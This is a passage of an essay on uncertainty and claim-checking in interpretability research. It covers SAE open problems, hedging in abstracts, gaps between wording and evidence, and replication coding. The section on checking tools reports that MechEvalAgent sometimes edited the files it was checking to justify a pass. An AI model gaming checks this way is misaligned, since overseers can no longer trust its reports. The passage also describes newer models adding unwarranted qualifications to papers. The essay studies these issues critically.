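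Templeton and colleagues considered cross-layer superposition "very fundamental". A network may spread one feature over several layers, in which case an SAE applied to one layer captures only part of it. Anthropic's main response in 2025 was the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE in which a single feature can contribute to many later layers. This method may have introduced a new problem. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, is titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, where "unfaithful" means that a circuit doesn't match what the network does.

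Another item combined two obstacles. One of them, attention superposition, is still unsettled, and the team had come to doubt its first example of it in 2023. In Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Olah restated the team's early theory of attention in terms of features, which is a sign of continued interest but does not resolve the problem.

Interference weights have become a much bigger concern. These are accidental connections between unrelated features, which arise when a network packs many features into limited space, and they are hard to distinguish from useful connections. In May 2024 the team was "increasingly concerned" about them. By July 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by Olah, Turner and Conerly, described them as a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example. The paper added that the team had started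 studying single examples mainly to avoid this problem. The 2024 concern proved justified, although this is the assessment of the same group that raised it.

Templeton and colleagues also expected the number of features to be a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic still found SAEs unwieldy for studying transcripts, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations.

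The last item was scientists' limited understanding of features. Templeton and colleagues thought it plausible that some features are curved, higher-dimensional shapes instead of single directions. By July, other researchers' work on such features had led Olah to revise the team's definition of a linear representation, and he was "not at all confident" that the new definition would last. In 2025, Smith and colleagues doubted whether a model contains one true set of concepts.

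Six of the eight items were therefore still causing trouble in 2025 or 2026. This is only limited evidence of foresight, since hard problems in a young field rarely disappear within two years, and a list of well-known difficulties would have done about as well. The authors' judgements of severity are better evidence, because they called the training data a superficial limitation and cross-layer superposition a fundamental one, and that distinction has held up so far. They were less accurate about shrinkage, which they expected to do serious harm but which better training methods soon reduced.

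### What the lists left out

A list of open questions can also leave out problems that belong on it. Readers can check Anthropic's list against the problems that the DeepMind team cited in 2025 as reasons for losing enthusiasm about SAEs, because Anthropic's researchers did not choose those problems.

| Problem raised in 2025 | On the 2024 lists? |
|---|---|
| No ground truth for features | Yes |
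| Missing features | Yes |
| Absorption: a general feature stays silent where a more specific one takes over | No |
| Composition: one feature merges several concepts | No |
| Low sensitivity: a feature often stays silent when its concept is present | No, but the May paper mentions the difficulty of measuring it |
| Simpler methods match or beat SAEs on practical tasks | No, but the May paper leaves the question open |

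Absorption and composition were real omissions, though perhaps not the most serious. Smith and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to SAE training, had already made substantial progress on both.

In the body of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues report that they checked whether text about the Golden Gate Bridge was present when the bridge feature was active. They found it harder to measure the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it was active when such text was present. The team tried again in July 2024 by having Claude rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts. Too few of the passages were about the bridge to draw a conclusion, and the other three features didn't fully match the concepts the team had assigned to them.

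The comparison with simpler methods had the greatest practical effect. Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison themselves, building probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. In most cases, the probes failed to steer Claude as intended. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the features' advantage over probes was compelling in practice, and that they had not rigorously compared their features with other steering methods. They also said the work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on about 4,000 examples, the probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did. This answers part of the question Templeton and colleagues left open, but doesn't contradict their result, which concerned steering with very few examples.

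The most damaging problem was in the paper but not in its limitations section, so someone who scored only that section would conclude that the paper had missed it. A likely reason for the omission is that both lists cover obstacles to a complete account of a network. In July, Olah started from the view that researchers had made "very significant progress" on superposition, largely through SAEs, and asked what would still stand in the way. The doubts in 2025 were about whether SAEs worked well enough to be worth building on.

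Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed that the comparison exposed a fault in SAEs. Replying to the DeepMind post, he argued that even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might do no better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which was never the central claim about SAEs. If he is right, the most important thing the lists left out was a limit on what interpretability is useful for, which no list of technical obstacles to better SAEs would have included.

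## How do conference papers express doubt, and does their wording match their evidence?

Lab teams choose what to put on a list of open questions. Conference authors have less choice, because organisers may require a limitations section or a checklist. Authors still choose the wording of each sentence, and researchers have studied that wording far more closely than they have studied status notes.

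### Hedges and boosters

Hyland treats hedges and boosters as parts of a writer's stance, along with attitude markers ("surprisingly") and self-mention ("we argue"). A hedge leaves readers room to disagree, and a booster removes it. Both are choices about how to address a reader, so two teams with the same evidence and confidence could word a claim differently, one writing "these heads perform the task" and the other "these heads may perform the task".

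Hyland's three reasons for hedging (precision, self-protection and respect for the reader) lead to different kinds of sentence. Suppose researchers disable three attention heads, and the model then does worse at a task on most prompts. If they write "accuracy fell on most of the prompts we tried", they are being precise about where the result holds. If they write "these results suggest that the heads perform the task", they may be protecting themselves in case someone later finds other heads that do the same job. If they write "one possible reading is that the heads perform the task", they are showing respect for readers who prefer another explanation.

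Researchers who count hedges by computer can't separate these motives. A program that searches for "suggest" and "possible" will miss "on most of the prompts we tried", which gives the reader more information than either word. If "prove" is on its list of boosters, it will also count "we do not prove" as a confident statement.

### Limitations sections and checklists

ACL Rolling Review manages peer review for many language-processing conferences, including the ACL's own. Its current rules require every paper to have a section titled "Limitations" at the end, before the references. The section doesn't count toward the limit of eight pages for a long paper or four for a short one. Editors reject papers that lack it without sending them to reviewers. The section was optional until the December 2023 round of submissions.

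Authors may not introduce new methods, analyses or results in the limitations section. This stops them from hiding experiments outside the page limit, but it also stops them from mentioning quick, tentative results there, which can be useful. Heimersheim could tell forum readers about a quick extra test on random data and warn them not to trust it. In an ACL paper, he would have to put the test in the main text or leave it out.

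NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, relies more on self-assessment. Under its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors must complete a checklist and attach it to the paper. The first question on the *Paper Checklist* is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. According to the guidance, claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". Authors may mention more ambitious goals as motivation if they make clear that they haven't reached them.

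The two systems also create different incentives. ACL doesn't count limitations toward its page limit. NeurIPS allows nine pages for the main text and, in at least one track, includes the discussion of limitations in that count, so a paragraph about weaknesses leaves less room for results.

NeurIPS also has something close to the preliminary labels on lab posts. Authors choose a contribution type for their paper, and one option, "Concept & Feasibility", is for high-risk ideas with preliminary results. NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) describe these as ideas too broad to validate in a single paper. On a forum or a lab's website, a preliminary label excuses work that falls short of a paper. But NeurIPS expects "Concept & Feasibility" papers to be highly novel and significant, so a reader shouldn't assume that they are weaker than the rest.

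Every ACL paper now has a limitations section, so its presence is no more informative than Anthropic's lab-meeting notice. Its contents could still be informative, like the items on an open-questions list. But the section applies to the whole paper and comes after the conclusion, so someone who reads only the abstract can gauge doubt only from the hedges there.

### Fewer hedges in abstracts

Those hedges have become rarer in abstracts. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 44,946 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. The rate of ten hedges drawn from Hyland's work, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of seven assertive words, including "demonstrate", "prove" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

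The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so there was about one of these hedges for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four afterwards. Even in the earlier period, roughly two-thirds of abstracts or more had none of the ten, so most papers would tie in a ranking by how cautious their abstracts are. The typical abstract had one or two of the assertive words, but some of these, such as "achieve" and "outperform", usually report a score and are weak evidence of how sure the authors are.

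Jang and colleagues think language models removed the hedges. They argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, they would also have used more assertive words. They also found that some stock phrases spread quickly after ChatGPT. For example, the share of abstracts containing "existing methods often" grew about tenfold. A changing mix of conferences can't explain the fall in hedging, because hedging also fell by 31.1% within NeurIPS and 20.7% within ICLR.

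The argument from assertive words is weak, since authors could become bolder just by dropping "may". The size of the fall is also hard to explain by heavy editing alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period, the other abstracts kept the old rate of 1.88, and the modified abstracts contained no hedges at all, the average would be 0.775 × 1.88 ≈ 1.46, which is almost exactly the observed figure. But the models are unlikely to have removed every hedge. Either they edited more abstracts at these conferences than the estimate suggests, perhaps lightly, or something else changed as well, such as the topics people write about. Jang and colleagues didn't control for topic or paper length.

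### Extra caution from newer models

More recent evidence points the other way. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 language models to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. They counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the text the model was given. They also tracked whether the model kept each original claim, softened it (by weakening it or limiting it to the tested settings) or retracted it (by writing that it doesn't hold or that the authors haven't shown it).

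| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The instruction mattered as much as the model. When the team asked only for polishing, none of the models added more qualifications than the original authors had used. Qualifications rose when the prompt mentioned peer review, and rose most when it told the model to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. A request to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect. Even when the team asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many qualifications as it did under the peer-review prompt.

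Some of this caution was deserved. Two PhD students checked 58 claims in GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers. They agreed that the model had retracted 18 of them, that 13 of those retractions were warranted, and that one was unnecessary. The model retracted no claim that both students thought the paper supported. It did weaken a few supported claims. One paper had concluded that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify research more than other summaries do, and its readability scores confirmed this, but GPT-6-astra wrote that the comparison didn't establish it.

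The added qualifications were less useful. The students also judged 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. Many were redundant because the authors had already limited the claim.

When Liao and colleagues had another model cut only the qualifying words from the rewrites, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of ten. Scores fell further where the model had cut more, so part of the drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished versions and rated the authors as less certain, at 3.4 out of five instead of 4.4. The group was very small, but the difference was large.

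The two studies are compatible. The newest papers in SciZoom are older than GPT-5.5, the first version that clearly added more qualifications than the authors had used. The measures also differ, since Liao and colleagues counted unsupported qualifications that a model had added, while the SciZoom team counted all hedges, including ones an editor might delete while polishing. If authors used earlier models mainly to polish and now use newer ones to prepare for review, hedging in abstracts could fall for some years and then rise, even if researchers stayed equally sure of their results.

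This makes it harder to use hedges as evidence of how confident an author is. A qualification that GPT-6-astra adds to satisfy an imagined reviewer is an extreme case of Hyland's protective hedge, because the named author may never have had the doubt it expresses. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to disclose when they use AI for writing beyond proofreading and predictive text, but readers can't tell from a general disclosure which hedges came from the model.

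### Scoring a claim against its own paper

Counting hedges doesn't show whether a paper's wording matches its evidence. For example, "proves" is the right word for a proof but too strong for a graph. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this mismatch directly by scoring each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

James and colleagues used eight language models to pick out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The same models then searched the rest of each paper, including tables and figures, for evidence related to each claim. Each model scored the claim once from the paper alone and once more with each of the paper's peer reviews. For each claim held back for testing, the researchers averaged all its scores.

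Including the reviews raised the average score by only 0.028, and the scores with and without them were strongly correlated (0.79). Two researchers with PhD-level training rated 30 claims each, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The team also trained smaller models to score claims on their own, using the individual scores for claims from other papers. The best of these models had an average error of 0.153 when compared with the averaged scores. To test whether this model responded to wording, the researchers took a claim from a paper about how a language model's numerical representations of sentences change during training and reworded it, keeping the evidence the same.

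| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| The authors "formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| There is a "consistent" movement inward, which "clarifies" under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| The representations move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" at work | 0.1 |

The order makes sense because the paper had graphs and measurements but no proof. But the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 is smaller than the model's typical error, so only the larger differences mean much. The lowest-scoring version also makes a smaller claim, as "may contribute to refusals" does, so a paper can get a good score by claiming very little.

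RIGOURATE is a tool for checking individual claims, and James and colleagues give no overall rate of overstatement for the field. They limited their sample to papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so contentious papers are missing. RIGOURATE's score depends only on what is in the paper, so if an experiment has an unnoticed bug, a claim that describes its results exactly will score close to 0 and still be false.

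### From "a probe reads X" to "the model encodes X"

The most detailed study of wording in interpretability itself is a pilot in *Position*, where Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted both claims and methods into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Papers that argue for a change in research practice often have titles that begin with "Position", and two more appear below.

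| Level | Question | Methods that can answer it | Words that claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A go together with B? | Linear probes, looking at which inputs activate a feature | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Activation patching, steering vectors, disabling components | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this particular input, would changing A have changed B? | Tests that a component is necessary, or that no other circuit does the job | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

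Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues therefore gave each claim a gap score, the level of its wording minus the level of the method used to support it. The score is zero if the method is at the same level or higher.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the activity in one layer of a model, and the probe can tell with 95% accuracy whether the subject of a sentence is plural. This level-1 evidence supports the claim that the information can be read from that layer. If the researcher writes that "the model encodes plurality", the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, because the study's codebook puts "encodes" at level 3.

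The stronger wording could easily be wrong. Many different probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions in the activity, and the model may not use any of them. The probe might also have learned something else, such as the length of the word. To reach level 2, the researcher would have to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the model switches from "are" to "is". A level 3 claim is about what would have happened in one specific sentence if that activity had been different and everything else relevant had stayed the same. Supporting such a claim requires a theory of how the parts of the model fit together, which researchers rarely have.

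Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, drawn from conferences, workshops and preprints. They could score 185 of the claims:

- 86 claims (46.5%) had no gap.
- 76 (41.1%) were one level too high. Typically, the researchers had patched activity and then described "the circuit", as though there could be only one.
- 23 (12.4%) were two levels too high, like the example of the probe.

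Readers could take 53.5% of the claims as stronger than the method allows (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). In 12 cases, the only reason was the word "the" or a verb that researchers often use loosely. Without those cases, the rate falls to 47%.

The share of claims with a gap was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so the short length of abstracts doesn't explain the gaps. This suggests a habit across the field. The share varied more by type of research, averaging 64% in papers on circuit discovery compared with 35% in applied work. One of the two papers that the team held up as models of good wording was about probes for monitoring AI systems in use. It described how well the probes worked, not what the AI system "represents".

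### How much weight the pilot can bear

The 53.5% depends heavily on who coded the claims. The main coder was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight. When the team gave the same claims to seven language models with a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and this time it found a gap in only 41.9%. That is below the confidence interval for the original figure, because the interval allows for chance in the selection of papers but not for differences between coders. All seven models agreed on the level of a claim's wording only about a third of the time, and their overall agreement on this (0.56) missed the researchers' preset target of 0.6. People set the definitions, judged about 25 claims and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those 43 claims, 84% needed no correction.

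The scheme isn't fully consistent either. The codebook treats "encodes" as a level-3 word, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that evidence from an intervention would settle whether a model encodes something. The sentence about plurality therefore has a gap of two under the codebook, zero under the checklist and one under the intervention standard. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information, and the sentence would be accurate in that sense.

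Claims worded at level 3 also could not pass, because 36 claims relied on level-1 methods, 150 on level-2 methods, and none on level-3 methods. Any sentence with "computes" or "the circuit" therefore automatically counted as a gap, however thorough the experiments were.

The treatment of hedges is the most important limit for comparing papers with posts. Joshi and colleagues coded "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", and the hedge only lowered the coder's confidence in the rating. They chose this because they wanted to know what someone skimming the paper might take away. As a result, an author who hedges every sentence gets the same gap scores as one who never does. An author who writes "the circuit" in the abstract also gets no credit for acknowledging in the discussion that others may exist. The coder noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap, so counting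 hedges might not have changed the total much.

The study can't show whether forum authors match their wording to their evidence better than conference authors do, because the team didn't code forum posts as a group. It used Alignment Forum posts only to look for news of replications. For each claim, the coder recorded whether later work had replicated it fully, partly or not at all, or whether there was no evidence. This information is needed to test whether claims with a gap fail more often. The team's analysis code includes tables for that comparison, but they are switched off, and the paper reports no result.

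Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They give a counterexample from their sample, an unnamed paper that described an algorithm that a network had learned as fully reverse-engineered. That claim went beyond what the paper's methods could strictly establish, but several other groups have since replicated the findings.

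The gap between wording and evidence also appears outside interpretability. Oh (2026), in *Position*, studied papers that describe a model as "state of the art", which often means only that it has the best average score across a set of tests. Readers tend to assume that such a model is better by a meaningful margin, wins on most of the tests, and would stay ahead if someone removed a few of them. Oh checked these assumptions on ten public leaderboards and found that at least one was false in more than half of the comparisons between top models. On the leaderboard Oh examined most closely, the problem was worst among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim state of the art.

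### Assumptions that authors leave out

A claim can also go beyond its evidence without strong verbs if it depends on an unstated assumption. In activation patching, for example, copying activity from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower might make a model place the Colosseum in Paris. This shows that the copied activity changed the answer. To conclude that the model normally uses the patched layer to work out the city, the researcher must also assume that the copied activity didn't affect the answer through a pathway that is usually inactive. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can mislead researchers in roughly this way.

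Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such premises identification assumptions, a term they borrow from economics, where authors are expected to state them. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they checked had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five of the ten offered a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three more did so with caveats. The other two kept these issues separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

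Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a measure of success for the missing assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. These results are weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as year and venue, which would rarely show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but it could equally show that the coding rules were unclear.

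The smaller audit is better evidence because the coder searched the main text, but there was only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately. Its standard for disclosure is also strict. It lists *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the ten papers, as making no explicit statement of its assumptions. Lin and Liu say that work on SAEs assumes, among other things, that the SAE has found all the features that matter. Templeton and colleagues had written plainly, in a list of limitations, that they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, but the audit did not count this as disclosure.

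Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their checklists. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, they would report a test of it, work out how their conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they would discuss what they could still conclude if their main assumptions failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that referees learn to tell real assumptions from token ones.

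Papers would help later readers more by numbering their assumptions than by adding more hedges such as "may". In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that an SAE's features are the network's basic units. If earlier papers had listed that assumption next to the claims that relied on it, readers could have seen at once which claims to doubt.

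## How can one tell whether an interpretability claim survived?

Even when a claim's wording fits the evidence in its paper, someone has to test it again to find out whether it is true. Later authors often write that they "replicated" a claim, but they can mean anything from rerunning the original code to finding the same result in a different network.

### Four ways to test a claim again

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility (getting consistent results from the same data and code) from replicability (getting consistent results from new data on the same question). For interpretability claims, one also needs to test whether the finding holds in other models or on other kinds of input, and whether it beats simple baselines.

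Suppose a team reports that one feature drives refusals in a small chat model. The model refuses 90% of 200 dangerous requests, but only 30% after the team switches the feature off. Other researchers then test the claim in all four ways:

| Test | What the researchers do | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | Rerun the team's code on the team's requests | Refusals fall from 90% to 30% again |
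| Fresh experiment | Write new code and 200 new requests for the same model | Refusals fall from 88% to 33% |
| Other models | Switch off the closest matching feature in three other chat models | Refusals fall by five points at most |
| Baseline | Switch off random features of similar strength in the original model | Refusals fall from 90% to 35% |

This feature apparently plays no special part in the model's refusals. Disturbing random features did almost as much damage, so the model seems to stop refusing whenever someone disturbs it enough. Most people would still say that the claim had replicated, because an independent group got nearly the same numbers.

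Other baselines test the method rather than the claim. If a linear probe predicted refusals as well as the feature did, the feature might still drive them, but there would be less reason to train an SAE to find it. The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge asks entrants to check random and trivial baselines, and notes that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

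Deciding what counts as the same finding in another model is harder. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models could correspond: they do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar places, connect to similar components, or have a similar geometry. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied much more. A claim about when such heads form would therefore have held up better than a claim about which layer they are in.

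### Five outcomes and a rule for borderline cases

After tests like these, a coder can give a claim one of five codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Upheld | The claim passed a test it could have failed, and holds as widely as the author said |
| Narrowed | The claim is true of fewer models, inputs or cases than the author said |
| Reinterpreted | The measurements stand, but another explanation fits them better |
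| Refuted | The result does not hold even in the author's own setting |
| Untested | Nobody has run a test that the claim could have failed |

The coder should first write the claim down, keeping any limits on its scope ("in small models") but removing hedges ("may"), so that cautious wording alone can't help it survive. The coder then asks four questions in order and stops at the first "no":

1. Since publication, has anyone run a test that the claim could have failed? If not, it is untested.
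2. Does the result hold in the original setting, after corrections for any errors? If not, it is refuted.
3. Does the author's explanation still fit better than its rivals? If not, it is reinterpreted.
4. Does the claim hold as widely as the author said? If not, it is narrowed.

A claim that gets four yeses is upheld. When the evidence is evenly split, the coder answers "yes" and flags the claim, so others can redo the tally with flagged claims counted the other way.

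The invented claim about refusals counts as reinterpreted, because the numbers replicate but the explanation fails. The claim's failure in other models doesn't change that verdict, since the team made no claim about them. The replication scale that Joshi and colleagues used has no separate code for reinterpreted claims.

Whether a claim is coded as having survived can depend on how the coder words it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In one example, the model had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the next line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the rhyme only when the researchers did it at the line break.

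Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, split the claim into three parts: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model holds a plan there. Jacopin then tried a similar intervention on four much smaller open models, and only the first part held up. The intervention worked at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had their strongest effect at the end of the prompt in 25 of 30 trials, though the effect was usually far weaker. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the model wrote that word first in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme at the end of the line didn't change.

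The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes remains untested, because nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the full experiment on that model. The broader claim that language models in general plan their rhymes is better described as "narrowed". Other researchers have reported such planning in some open models and argue that it emerges as models get larger. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition and not a refutation, and warns that the search for features could have missed a plan stored in a different form. An earlier paper by Jacopin described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's, even though the intervention worked at a different position.

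The survival rate can depend heavily on the rule used to decide which claims survived. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. Thirteen measures of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. On the most common measure, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 55.1% of claims succeeded, but the rate was 49.3% when each paper counted once. Anyone who compares forum posts with conference papers should therefore choose the rule before looking at the outcomes. Reporting two rates would also help, one for upheld claims alone and one that includes narrowed claims.

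### Tools for checking claims

Checking claims by hand is slow. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system meant to do some of the checking. It reads an interpretability project's report, runs the code, and fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results replicate, and whether they extend to new models or data.

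On 30 projects, MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges found and another 51 they missed. In one project, the report gave a score of 0.66 for how closely a circuit's output tracked the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The scores differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45%.

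These figures come from a small, unusual sample of 30 projects, 20 of which were produced by AI agents. Only one person judged each project, and all three judges were authors of the paper. A failed check doesn't mean a claim is false. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of a missing software package or a similar fault, and much of the disagreement with the judges was about whether repeated code counted as redundant. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. It could help a coder find claims that need a closer look, but a person would still have to assign the codes.

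AI agents can also attempt the replication. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and fixed in advance which number each agent had to reproduce and how close it had to get. Setting these criteria in advance would suit interpretability claims too. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those released with code, data and trained models, 27% of those missing the trained models, and 15% of those missing the code.

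Most of those failures are weak evidence about the papers. The agents typically gave up early, using 29% of their computing budget on average, and none of them ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An earlier replication effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. A coder should therefore not count an agent's failed attempt as a test unless someone can trace the failure to the claim.

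Success can mislead too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already described. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but the team gives several reasons why such a match is a weak test:

- **The published explanation may be wrong or incomplete.** Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary passages, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.
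- **The agent may already know the answer.** One of the circuits, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the team asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment.
- **The answer may be easy to guess.** Researchers have described only a few circuits in detail, and the plausible explanations for each are limited.
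- **A match reveals nothing about the research behind it.** A simpler system that couldn't design its own experiments did about as well as the agent.

When the team mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for the GPT-2 circuit, accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memory wasn't the whole explanation. Below 70%, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

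Some developers now grade how the research was done as well as its answer. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that tried to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, and the grading covered its choice of methods and whether it had substituted smaller datasets without saying so. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads in the same group are more interchangeable, groups published by human researchers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore capture something real, although the description of what interchangeable heads do could still be wrong.

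*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026), from a group based mainly at the AI company Martian, proposes a single website where researchers could attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim at any time. The site would be rather like an extended LessWrong. The paper opens with a dispute over group-composition networks, in which two peer-reviewed papers reached conflicting conclusions. The site would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If an assumption turned out to be false, the site would mark down every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

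A record like this would make it much easier to code whether a claim survived, but the site has no users yet. Lan and colleagues concede that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and hope that public portfolios of reviews would help. They also plan to let software estimate the probability that each claim is valid, but people would still have to verify the estimates.

### Which claims get tested

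A coder can record only the tests that somebody ran and reported, and researchers prefer to retest famous claims. The experiments of both Haklay and Bai include the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John and a circuit for completing acronyms. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for 2026 also favours prominent work. It welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, but only of papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025, so researchers can't submit retests of forum posts there. The BlackboxNLP organisers say that critical work on interpretability methods often lacks a suitable venue, and Lan and colleagues say that useful criticism gets lost in chat servers and social media threads.

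Random sampling doesn't fully solve this problem. The organisers of the social-science project drew their papers at random, but researchers chose which ones to work on based on their interests and resources, and started on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications.

Researchers can also drop preliminary claims without reporting that they failed. Suppose 60 of 100 preliminary claims are true. Researchers follow up and confirm 30 of the true ones, but they abandon most of the false ones and report only five failures. Among the reported results, 30 of 35 claims survived, or 86%. If researchers retest all of another 100 claims from famous papers and 70 hold up, the famous papers appear less reliable than the preliminary posts, even though 70% of their claims held up and only 60% of the preliminary claims are true.

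Vague claims are hard to refute. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers use words like "circuit" and "mechanism" for different things, which makes results hard to compare across papers. If an author writes that a circuit "is involved in" refusals, almost any later finding will be compatible with that claim. A coder who can't describe a result that would have counted against a claim should mark it untested, even if many papers cite it approvingly.

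Because of these biases, the share of claims that nobody has tested matters as much as the survival rate. Comparisons should also use claims of the same age, because older claims have had more time to fail.

### How many claims a comparison needs

Suppose 80% of the claims that authors marked as confident survive, against 60% of those they marked as tentative. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number of claims needed in each group to detect such a difference, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two survival rates and *p̄* is their average:

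*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

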